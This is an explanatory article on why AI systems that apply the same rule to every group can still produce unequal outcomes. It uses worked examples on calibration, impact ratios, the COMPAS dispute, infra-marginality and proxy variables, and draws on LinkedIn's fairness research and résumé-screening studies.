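# Why AI systems that treat every group the same can still produce unequal outcomes

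## What it means to treat everyone the same and get unequal results

Employers, lenders, hospitals and websites use AI systems to score, rank and select people. Such a system treats people identically when it applies the same model, inputs and cut-off to everyone. Often it is also group-blind, meaning that its makers build and run it without using race, sex or another protected trait (one on which the law forbids discrimination) as an input. A group-blind system that treats everyone identically can still turn down one group more often than another, or misjudge its members more often. Statisticians, economists, computer scientists and lawyers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may hold in the same case.

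A recruiter might search a professional network for engineers and get back 80 men and 20 women, even though the model behind the search scores equally qualified people equally. The search could have matched 800 men and 200 women, with the model selecting 10% of each group. It could also have matched 500 men and 500 women, with the model selecting 16% of the men and 4% of the women because the men's profiles contained more of what the model counts as qualification. The recruiter sees the same list either way, but the selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision, is the same for men and women in the first case and different in the second.

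### LinkedIn's division of the problem

LinkedIn runs searches of this kind, and in 2023 its researchers published a framework for deciding which part of the fairness problem their AI engineers should solve. They split the problem in two because many definitions of fairness contradict one another and what counts as fair varies from product to product. Slides for a Data Council conference talk, *Building Responsible and Trustworthy Generative AI Products* (2024), summarize the split as "AI Fairness = Equal AI Treatment + Product Equity". Equal AI treatment concerns the model, whose scores should mean the same thing for everyone. Product equity concerns how well the product as a whole serves groups that start from different positions.

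Under this division, the list of 80 men and 20 women does not show a fault in the model, provided that equally qualified men and women really do get equal scores. The company may still want to act on the imbalance, but it would do so through product design. LinkedIn already had a tool of roughly that sort. Fortune (2022) reported the launch of Diversity Nudges, a feature for keeping a balance of men and women among candidates. It could not do the same for race, age or sexuality because LinkedIn lacked the data. Saint-Jacques of LinkedIn had already told Fortune (2020) that a company should study how its algorithms affect different groups as well as how they work, since the same treatment may leave outcomes unequal.

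LinkedIn does not appear to have revised the formula since. In *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) described a way to run "equal treatment" tests by race. They limited their aim to biases in LinkedIn's own AI systems, which are within its control. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (June 2026) added new measures but still presented them as tests of equal treatment. Both papers are about measurement, so they don't show how much LinkedIn now does about product equity.

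### Same rule, same accuracy, same results

Someone who calls a system fair because it treats everyone the same may mean that it applies the same rule to everyone, is equally accurate for every group, or gives every group the same results. A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, an employer could screen 100 applicants from each of two groups with the same automated test and pass mark, and still pass more applicants from one group than from the other.

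| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do the job well | 60 | 60 |
| Passed the test | 50 | 30 |
| Passed, and would do the job well | 40 | 21 |

Both groups face the same rule and have the same base rate, meaning how common the predicted outcome is in a group, of 60 in 100. But the results and the accuracy differ. An applicant who passes has an 80% chance of doing good work in group A and a 70% chance in group B, so the test lacks calibration, the property that a given score means the same chance of the outcome in every group. Of the 60 suitable applicants in each group, 20 fail in group A and 39 fail in group B. The false positive rate, the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flags as having it, is nearly the same, at 10 in 40 for group A and 9 in 40 for group B, so an employer who looked only at that number would find little wrong.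 A test can behave like this if it measures something, such as familiarity with a certain school curriculum, that is more closely linked to good work in one group than in the other.

In these terms, LinkedIn's tests of equal treatment are tests of accuracy. Osoba and colleagues describe one for ranked lists. The testers take every pair of neighbours in which a member of one group is directly above a member of another. They find out afterwards how relevant each person was to the search, subtract the lower-ranked person's relevance from the higher-ranked person's, and average the differences. If the average is zero or above for every pairing of groups, the order reflects relevance. If it is negative, the system has been placing people from one group below less relevant people from another. The team ran this test on a live system that ranks members, with Black, Hispanic and Native American members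 pooled into one group, and found no sign in the top six ranks that the system placed them too low or too high.

A list of 80 men and 20 women could easily pass that test, because the calculation uses only the order of neighbours, not the number of people from each group. The finding of low bias is also somewhat weaker than it sounds. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race, so the company estimates the probability of each race from members' surnames and locations. Members whose surnames and locations reveal little count almost equally towards every group, which, as the team acknowledges, pulls measured gaps towards zero. The team also reports a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals (the ranges of values compatible with the data) do not overlap, but two groups can differ by more than chance would explain even when their intervals overlap slightly.

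Getting the same results can mean giving up the same rule. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, presented a method that LinkedIn put to work in its Recruiter search. Let $p$ be the share of women among the candidates who match a search. The number of women in the first $k$ places, $c_k$, must then satisfy

$$\lfloor pk \rfloor \le c_k \le \lceil pk \rceil$$

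for every $k$, which is to say that it must equal $pk$, rounded down or up. With women at 20% of the matches, the first 25 places hold five women. The program fills each place with the highest-scoring candidate from whichever group has fallen furthest behind its share, so it compares women only with women and men only with men. That ranking is not group-blind. Nor does it aim at equal numbers: a pool of 800 men and 200 women still yields a list of 80 and 20.

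Outside researchers Behzad, Devic and colleagues have since checked the results in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They collected about 26,000 ranked candidates from 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025, and found women under-represented in roughly the first 100 places. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because they inferred gender from first names and could see only candidates within three steps of their own account's connections. They also could not confirm that LinkedIn still used the 2019 method.

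Equal results can also hide unequal treatment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, so that the two effects cancel and the group's overall rate looks normal. Ferrara proposes comparing explanations instead of decisions. An auditor works out how much each input contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to guess people's group from those contributions alone. If it guesses better than chance, the groups are getting decisions for different reasons. This standard is stricter than identical treatment, because a single rule applied to everyone would fail it whenever the inputs carry enough information about group membership.

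### Putting a number on unequal results

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice harms one protected group more than others. UK and EU law call the counterpart of disparate impact indirect discrimination. A group-blind model avoids the most obvious form of disparate treatment but can still face a disparate impact claim. An employer may answer that claim by justifying the practice, unless the challenger can point to a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

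The usual first measurement is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The invented employer passed 30 of 100 applicants from group B and 50 of 100 from group A, so the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.50, and the impact ratio is 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny, as this one does. The employer would have needed to pass 40 applicants from group B to reach 0.8. For the recruiter's list, the ratio is 1 if 800 men and 200 women matched the search, and 0.25 if 500 of each did.

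Ferrara objects to relying on a single number like this because it gives false alarms for small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. If the employer had passed 3 of 10 applicants in group B and 5 of 10 in the other group, the ratio would again be 0.6, but one more pass in group B would raise it to 0.8. With 10,000 applicants in each group, 4,500 passes against 5,000 would give a ratio of 0.9, which is above the threshold, even though chance would almost never produce a gap of 500 people. The ratio also cannot distinguish bias from the effect of a factor that the employer may legitimately consider.

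### Five ways in which data mining disadvantages a group

*Big Data's Disparate Impact*, by the technology law scholars Barocas and Selbst (2014; published in the *California Law Review* in 2016), gives the standard list of causes. It covers data mining, the automated search for patterns that predict something. The causes are the choice of target, the training data, the choice of inputs, proxies, and deliberate masking.

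A model's target, the quantity it learns to predict, may only stand in for what its users care about. LinkedIn's relevance score, for example, combines estimates of how qualified a candidate is and how willing the candidate is to respond, because, as Behzad and colleagues explain, recruiters have no use for people who never reply. Some years ago the company found that its matching algorithms, which ranked people partly on how likely they were to apply or answer, were referring more men than women for open roles. Men often pursue new jobs more aggressively than women, according to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021), and LinkedIn built a second AI program to counteract the effect. So the premise that equally qualified people get equal scores can fail when the score measures something besides qualification, even if no one enters sex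 into the model.

If past recruiters passed over women, a model trained on their choices will tend to do the same. Even accurate data may record patterns of exclusion that people outside the company created. Researchers call a disparity in one decision systemic discrimination when it comes from discrimination in other decisions, made earlier or elsewhere. The model can then add to the problem through a feedback loop, in which its decisions determine the data it later learns from. For example, a candidate whom no recruiter sees has no chance to do well in the job, so the later data can't include that success.

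A model can only tell people apart by the inputs it is given. If those include the name of an applicant's university but no sample of the applicant's work, the model will judge graduates of little-known universities crudely, and some groups include more of these graduates. An input can also be a proxy, meaning that it carries information about group membership without naming the group. In a mock calculation by Badrinarayanan and colleagues using LinkedIn's method of estimating race, the surname Diaz and one California ZIP code together give an 81% probability that a person is Hispanic.

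Masking is the deliberate use of any of these mechanisms by someone who wants to discriminate and blame the result on the data. Only masking requires intent. A badly chosen target, skewed training data, crude inputs and proxies can all disadvantage a group even when everyone involved means well, and Barocas and Selbst think that discrimination by data mining almost always arises that way. They make a legal argument rather than count cases, so "almost always" is best read as a judgement. They add that the lack of intent makes the source of the problem unusually hard to identify.

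### Why the kind of evidence matters

The same gap in results can have different causes. In the invented employer's case, group B did worse because the test predicted its members' performance less accurately. The same gap would appear if only 36 of group B's 100 applicants would do the job well, and the test passed 24 of them along with six who would not. The employer would again pass 30 people from group B, and the impact ratio would again be 0.6. But the test would now pass two-thirds of the suitable applicants in each group, and 80% of those who passed in each group would do the job well. The gap would arise because fewer people in group B were ready for the job, perhaps because of schooling, earlier discrimination or who chose to apply. The pass counts are identical in the two cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as records of how people performed later, internal documents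 that show what the model predicts, or an experiment that changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

In November 2025, women on LinkedIn began an informal experiment, posting under men's names or switching the gender on their profiles. *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025) collected some of the results. Lucy Ferguson changed her name for 24 hours and saw impressions rise 818% over the previous seven days. Rosie Taylor changed only her gender setting, and her reach rose 220%. Cass Cooper's visibility fell, which she attributed to the profile now registering her as a Black man. LinkedIn replied that its feed does not use age, race or gender as a signal, and that such side-by-side snapshots are unreliable. It has a point about the snapshots, because reach varies enormously from day to day and people with dramatic numbers are the most likely to share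 them. But its statement about signals, if true, establishes only that the feed is group-blind. As Hinchliffe notes, the feed does use position and network, and men's advantages in business would affect both. A proper test of the gender setting would publish the same posts at the same hours from many similar accounts, with the setting assigned at random. It still would not measure the advantage that comes through position and network.

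## Statistical theory: one rule applied to groups that differ

A modest difference between two groups can produce a large gap in results. To find out how large the gap will be, and when it is unavoidable, statisticians and economists imagine two groups that differ in only one respect and work out the results of applying the same rule to both.

### Different average scores

Suppose an employer gives the same test to two groups of equal size. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 0 in group A and −0.5 in group B. The groups overlap heavily. A randomly chosen member of B outscores a randomly chosen member of A 36% of the time. The share of a group that passes is

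$$1 - \Phi(c - \mu)$$

where $c$ is the cut-off, $\mu$ is the group's mean, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that falls below $x$.

| Cut-off | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 16% | 7% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.27 |

The groups and the test are the same in every row. An employer who accepts most applicants would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but a more selective employer with the same applicants would fall far short of it.

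The ratio falls because members of B become scarcer relative to members of A at higher scores. For every 100 members of A who score 0, there are 88 members of B. At a score of 1 there are 54, and at 2 there are 32. The impact ratio is an average of these figures over all the scores above the cut-off, so raising the cut-off removes the scores at which B is best represented. This effect depends on the shape of the curve. If the upper tails thinned out at a constant rate (an exponential curve), the ratio would be the same at every high cut-off. Real scores are seldom exactly normal, so the figures for very strict cut-offs are the least reliable.

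The size of the disparity also depends on how it is measured. When the cut-off rises from 0 to 1, the impact ratio gets worse, but the difference between the two pass rates shrinks from 19 percentage points to 9. At the lenient cut-off of −1, the impact ratio looks acceptable, but the employer rejects B at nearly twice the rate of A (31% versus 16%).

### Different base rates

A single rule can also make more mistakes about one group than another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that it sometimes has to, using an identity that links four quantities:

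$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

Here $p$ is the group's base rate and FPR is the false positive rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with that outcome whom the system flags.

The identity follows from counting. Suppose a group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 50%, and PPV and TPR are both 0.6. The system flags 300 of the 500 people with the outcome. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in all, 200 of them wrongly. Since 500 people don't have the outcome, the false positive rate is 40%. Now suppose a second group of 1,000 has a base rate of 30%, with the same PPV and TPR. The system correctly flags 180 of the 300 people with the outcome, so it flags 300 in all, 120 of them wrongly. Since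 700 people don't have the outcome, the false positive rate is 17%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system catches the same share of people with the outcome, but people without the outcome are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

If two groups have different base rates and a model has the same positive predictive value (PPV) for both, then its false positive rate or its true positive rate must differ between them, unless it makes no false positives. This is true however carefully the model is built.

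Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that are probabilities, before anyone applies a cut-off to them. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

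A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof is short. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate $p$. Write $y$ for the average score of people with the outcome and $x$ for the average score of people without it. Then

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

If two groups have the same $x$ and the same $y$, they must have the same base rate $p$. The only exception is perfect prediction, where $y = 1$ and $x = 0$. If $y$ is 0.6 in both groups and their base rates are 50% and 30%, $x$ is 0.40 and 0.17 respectively, the same figures as before.

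Requiring a score to meet the three conditions only approximately does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only when the case is close to one of the exceptions. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. For example, the invented employer's test was less accurate for one of two groups with the same base rate.

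### The dispute over COMPAS

Both results came out of an argument about COMPAS, a score sold by the company Northpointe that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The data came from Broward County, Florida, which used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts.

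| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| New arrest, among those flagged (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Flagged, among those with a new arrest (TPR) | 72% | 52% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (FPR) | 45% | 23% |

Northpointe replied that the right comparison was PPV, which was about the same for both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated by race. Both ProPublica's figures (the last row of the table) and Northpointe's (the third row) were correct. Because the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, COMPAS could have equalised both rows only by flagging a smaller share of the Black defendants who were later arrested again than of the white defendants who were.

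The identity accounts for the gap exactly. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants, which is the product of three factors. Their odds of a new arrest, $p/(1-p)$, were 1.63 times as high, their true positive rate was 1.38 times as high, and their slightly better PPV multiplied the rate by 0.85. The identity doesn't explain why any of the three differed between the groups. Chouldechova also calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one while holding PPV at 59% would require the score to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, up from 28%.

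However, differences in base rates may not explain the whole gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced that ratio to 1.72. COMPAS also uses answers to a questionnaire, which might explain the remaining gap, but the adjustment cannot show whether they do.

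ProPublica's data was also flawed. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters assembled the two-year file in a way that included too many reoffenders, so the overall reoffending rate was 45.1% instead of 36.2%. This barely affects the disputed error rates. The false positive rate, for example, is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The extra reoffenders do affect PPV, the measure Northpointe preferred.

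COMPAS was not calibrated by sex. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, against 47.5% of women. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found in the same data that women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Women reoffend less than men with similar records, so scoring both sexes by the same rule overstates women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

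### Different amounts of information

Two groups can have the same ability and the same base rate and still fare differently, if the model knows less about one of them. Let true ability be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups. The model never sees ability itself. It sees a record, such as a work history, that equals ability plus random noise. A record's reliability, $r$, is the share of its variation that comes from ability. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 in group A, where records are long, and 0.5 in group B, where they are thin, as some people's credit files are. The best estimate of a person's ability is then

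$$\hat\theta = r\,x + (1-r)\,\mu$$

where $x$ is the person's record and $\mu$ is average ability, here 0. Someone in A with a record of 2 gets an estimate of 1.6, and someone in B with the same record gets 1.0. At the other end, a record of −2 becomes −1.6 in A and −1.0 in B. The model pulls thin records further towards the average because an extreme result on little evidence is more likely to be luck.

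This narrows the spread of B's estimates, whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{r}$, or 0.71, compared with 0.89 in A. A cut-off at 1 selects 13% of A and 8% of B, an impact ratio of 0.60, although 16% of each group has a true ability above 1. The rule selects 64% of those able people in A and 33% in B. This gap can arise even if the model has no data on group membership, as long as it can distinguish long records from short ones. Its estimates are also calibrated, since people with an estimate of 1 have an average ability of 1 in both groups.

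Thin records put B behind only when the cut-off is above 0, whereas a lower average score would put B behind at every cut-off. A cut-off at 0 selects half of each group, and a cut-off at −1 selects 87% of A and 92% of B, because fewer members of B have estimates that low. The gap also depends on the model's correction. An employer who skipped it and applied the cut-off of 1 to the raw records would select 19% of A and 24% of B, because noise alone puts more of B above the cut-off.

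In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps used this formula to describe an employer who knows each worker's group, sees an imperfect signal of productivity, and pays what the worker seems likely to be worth. Economists call this statistical discrimination because the employer is making the best guess available, not acting on dislike of either group. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes the objection that Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain raised in 1977. In Phelps's model, two equally productive groups earn the same on average, even if one has noisier signals. The noisier group's best workers are paid less than they are worth, but its worst workers are paid more, so the errors cancel. Aigner and Cain did not think this should be called economic discrimination.

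A group as a whole loses out only if the reward does not rise in a straight line with estimated ability. Aigner and Cain's example was an employer who dislikes risk and so pays less for workers who are hard to judge. A pass mark departs from a straight line much more sharply. If the pass mark is 1, an applicant with an estimate of 0.9 gets nothing and one with 1.1 gets the job, so overestimating one person no longer offsets underestimating another who is able. Selection systems nearly always have a cut-off or a limited number of places, so Aigner and Cain's reassurance about averages is of little use for them.

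*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) builds on this set-up. In its model, minority and majority applicants are equally productive, and an objective signal is equally precise for both, but employers' subjective impressions are noisier for minority applicants. Employers rely on those impressions more for jobs with a lot of analytical or interpersonal work than for routine jobs. The same employer, with the same applicants, could therefore produce a gap between the groups for one vacancy and hardly any for another.

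Someone could also create unequal outcomes on purpose. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that judges applicants by ZIP code alone and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white applicants in the same ZIP code default equally often, the bank's scores are calibrated. If Black applicants mostly live in areas with high default rates, the bank can turn nearly all of them away, including those who would have repaid, and still pass a calibration check.

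### Error rates and the standard at the cut-off

In the thin-records example, the employer set the same bar of 1 for both groups. The people selected from A have an average ability of 1.45 and those selected from B an average of 1.32, so someone who saw only those averages might conclude that the employer had lowered the bar for B. The selection rates alone, 13% for A and 8% for B, might suggest that the employer had raised it.

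Average outcomes and error rates can mislead about whether a decision-maker holds two groups to the same standard. That depends on how the decision-maker treats people who only just pass or only just fail, but the averages also include many people who were never near the line. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a simple example. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and police can easily tell the high-risk drivers from the low-risk ones. Officers search anyone whose chance is above 10%, whatever their race. They find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers, so they seem to set a lower bar for searching Black drivers even though they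 use the same threshold for both groups.

False positive rates have the same weakness, which is the core of Corbett-Davies and Goel's criticism of how people read the COMPAS figures. They built their own model of violent reoffending from the Broward County data, and it ranked Black defendants by risk about as well as white defendants. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it gave the reoffender the higher score 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants. The false positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants. The researchers then deliberately made the model worse by grouping low-risk and high-risk Black defendants together and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal once the model could barely rank Black defendants better than chance, but few people would call that version fairer.

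They also imagine prosecutors who start enforcing laws against minor drug offences that disproportionately involve Black people. If the people newly arrested pose little risk of violence and the courts release all of them before trial, the false positive rate for Black defendants falls, because the number who do not reoffend rises while the number detained stays the same. By that measure, a policy that arguably harms Black people looks like an improvement.

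Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a single cut-off, applied to the most accurate available estimate of risk, is usually the right standard. They argue that a court should detain someone when the expected benefit of preventing a crime exceeds the harm of detention. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining a person does harm, the cut-off is a 50% risk. The argument holds only if those benefits and harms are the same for everyone, and they acknowledge that this can fail, for example if detention does more damage in one community than in another. The estimates must also use all the relevant information, and the ZIP-code bank shows that this condition matters. Still, the argument shows that unequal error rates alone are poor evidence of a double standard.

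### When the recorded base rates are wrong

All of this assumes that the base rates are accurate, and critics say nobody should assume that in criminal justice. COMPAS data record new arrests, and many offenders never get caught. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. She warns that fairness tests may mislead if the chance of getting caught differs between groups.

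Suppose 40% of each of two groups reoffend, but police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and three-quarters in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 20% and 30%. If a model predicts arrest with perfect calibration, a score of 30% means a 60% chance of reoffending in the lightly policed group and a 40% chance in the heavily policed one. A single cut-off for arrest risk is therefore harsher on the heavily policed group, and the usual checks would not detect this because they use the same arrest records.

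Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make this objection most forcefully in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They argue that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes, and they say they know of no evidence that Black people offend at a significantly higher rate. They also reanalysed the COMPAS data with methods meant to separate cause from correlation, and found that race raised people's risk scores and that common prediction models increased the racial bias already in the data. These estimates come from observational records, so they are reliable only if the researchers accounted for everything else that affects both arrests and scores.

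Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. They propose predicting arrests for violence instead, because they believe these are less distorted. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel take this as a sign of a real difference produced by past discrimination, and argue that a model is not unfair for measuring it accurately. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai would say that it is still a difference in arrests. The identity holds for any recorded outcome, so neither position affects it. The two sides disagree about whether the people counted as false positives really were false positives, which cannot be determined from the records they both use.

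### The same results from opposite causes

Even with perfect records, the usual statistics can fit contradictory explanations. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two imaginary towns where police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% of the red drivers they search and 44% of the blue. In one town, officers are harder on red drivers, searching them if they seem at least 30% likely to be carrying contraband, while the threshold for blue drivers is 35%. In the other, officers are harder on blue drivers, with thresholds of 30% for red and 25% for blue. The rates are the same in both towns because guilty and innocent blue drivers are easier to tell apart in the second.

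The team then tried to estimate the real thresholds from 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. In Raleigh, officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband on 16% of the Black drivers they searched and 13% of the white drivers. Those success rates suggest that officers had a lower threshold for searching white drivers, but the team's model estimated a lower threshold for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%). Across the 100 departments, the average estimated thresholds were 7% for Black drivers and 15% for white drivers.

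Those estimates rest on assumptions that the data cannot fully check. With four racial groups in 100 departments, the search and success rates give 800 numbers. A model that allowed every group in every department its own threshold, average risk and spread of risk would have 1,200 unknowns. The team reduced these to 606 by assuming that race and department each shift the distribution of risk separately, and that the distributions all belong to one family of curves. The model held up well in several tests, and the case for the team's reading of Raleigh is good, but it is based on Raleigh's records and applies only there. Theory alone can prove that a gap is possible, or that it must appear if certain assumptions hold. Which assumptions hold for a particular police force or AI system depends on what information it had about each group and how it used that information.

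## Proxies: why removing race or sex from the data does not remove its influence

Suppose a training scheme approves 70% of applicants from district X and 40% of applicants from district Y, and never asks about race. Its applicants come from two groups of equal size. Group A lives 80% in X and 20% in Y, and group B the reverse. The share of each group that gets a place is then

$$A:\; 0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.64 \qquad\quad B:\; 0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.8 \times 0.40 = 0.46$$

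The impact ratio is 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule. If half of each group lived in X and half in Y, both groups would have an approval rate of 55%. The approval rule is the same in both cases, so the gap depends on where people live, whatever their reasons for living there.

District is a proxy here. Someone who guessed "A" for every applicant from X and "B" for every applicant from Y would be right 80% of the time. Deleting the district would help only if nothing else in the file carried the same information. Usually something does, which computer scientists call redundant encoding. Suppose a file has eleven yes-or-no inputs, each true of 70% of group A and 30% of group B, and otherwise unrelated. One input identifies the group 70% of the time, a majority vote of three does so 78% of the time, and a majority vote of all eleven 92% of the time. None of the eleven closely matches race,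 and deleting any one barely reduces the accuracy. Real inputs overlap, so combining them raises accuracy more slowly.

### Testing whether the group is still in the data

Testers usually look for proxies by training a second model to predict people's recorded group from the remaining inputs, then checking its predictions on people who were not in its training data. Its accuracy needs a baseline, because if 90% of a firm's applicants are men, guessing "man" every time is 90% accurate without using any of the inputs.

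Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, using invented résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names, but the team added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two sexes. All 18 language models they tested could identify both traits, with F1 scores of at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for sex, where 1 is perfect.

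The team then removed the clues from the résumés one category at a time, languages last, and tested one model, Gemini 3 Flash, at each step. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity almost perfectly, and without any clues the ethnicity score fell to 0.13. Information about sex was spread across several lines. The score for sex was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering as well, and 0.98 with hobbies. Deleting only the languages might not hide ethnicity, because other lines, such as volunteering at a mosque, also pointed to it. The test didn't check this, since it always removed those lines before the languages. The clues were deliberately stereotyped (Bharatanatyam dance for Indian women, building computers for men), so ordinary résumés would probably reveal less.

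Software that writes a résumé can also add clues to the applicant's sex. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and had language models write a résumé for each profile under 40 different names. They then deleted the names, neutralised gendered job titles, and trained a simple classifier on word counts. It identified the sex implied by the deleted name 83% of the time for résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 88% for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where chance was 50%. The most useful word for the classifier was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more for women. Since only the names attached to each profile varied, the difference came from the language models.

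The same classifier could hardly tell Turkish names from German ones. This failure is weaker evidence than a success would be, because a better classifier might find a pattern that word counts miss.

Even a successful reconstruction shows only that the data contain information about the group. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes whether an input can be used to recreate the group from whether a model uses that input. If the training scheme ignored districts and allocated places by lottery, an applicant's district would still reveal the group 80% of the time. To show that a model uses an input, a tester has to inspect the model, or change the input and see whether the decision changes. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a method of inspection that searches a program for parts that are closely associated with the group and also influence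 the result.

Tan and colleagues also took the second route. They had the models choose between résumés that differed only in the added clues, and score each résumé separately. Résumés with clues associated with Chinese men did best on average in both tasks, and those with clues associated with Indian and Malay applicants tended to do worst. In a follow-up with four models, changing only the stated language was enough to make the models favour the Chinese-associated version. The clues therefore affected the decisions, but this doesn't show that the models worked out each applicant's ethnicity and acted on it. They may have treated Mandarin as a useful skill, although the team had excluded jobs that required a particular language.

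### Why an input predicts the outcome

Suppose the training scheme based its approval rates on past trainees, and 70% of those from X had finished the course, compared with 40% of those from Y. At least three different histories could explain those figures.

| Share who finished | A in X | B in X | A in Y | B in Y | All of X | All of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District only stands in for group | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% | 70% | 40% |
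| District itself matters | 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Mixture | 75% | 50% | 60% | 35% | 70% | 40% |

If district is only a stand-in, moving from Y to X does not change a trainee's chances. If district itself matters, perhaps because Y has no evening bus to the course, members of A and B from the same district do equally well. A group-blind model uses only the last two columns, so it produces the same scores and the same 18-point gap in all three cases.

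Statisticians describe the problem as omitted-variable bias. Write the chance of finishing as

$$y = \alpha + \beta d + \gamma g$$

where $d$ is 1 for district X and 0 for Y, and $g$ is 1 for group A and 0 for B. If the analyst leaves out $g$, the estimated effect of district is no longer $\beta$ but

$$\beta + \gamma\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in group A's share between the two districts, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the stand-in case this gives 0 + 0.6 × 50 = 30 percentage points. When district itself matters it gives 30 + 0, and in the mixture 15 + 0.6 × 25, which is also 30. The part $\gamma\delta$ is the group's influence, which the model now attributes to the district. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) makes the same point about models that predict reoffending: the effect of an omitted trait stays in the model through the permitted variables that correlate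 with it.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove that part. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) explain the steps in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. The analyst first fits the model with group included, which separates $\beta$ from $\gamma$. When scoring applicants, the analyst replaces each person's group with the population average, here 0.5. No applicant's score then depends on their own group, and district affects the score only through its own effect.

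| After the correction | Score in X | Score in Y | A approved | B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District only stands in for group | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |
| District itself matters | 70% | 40% | 64% | 46% | 0.72 |
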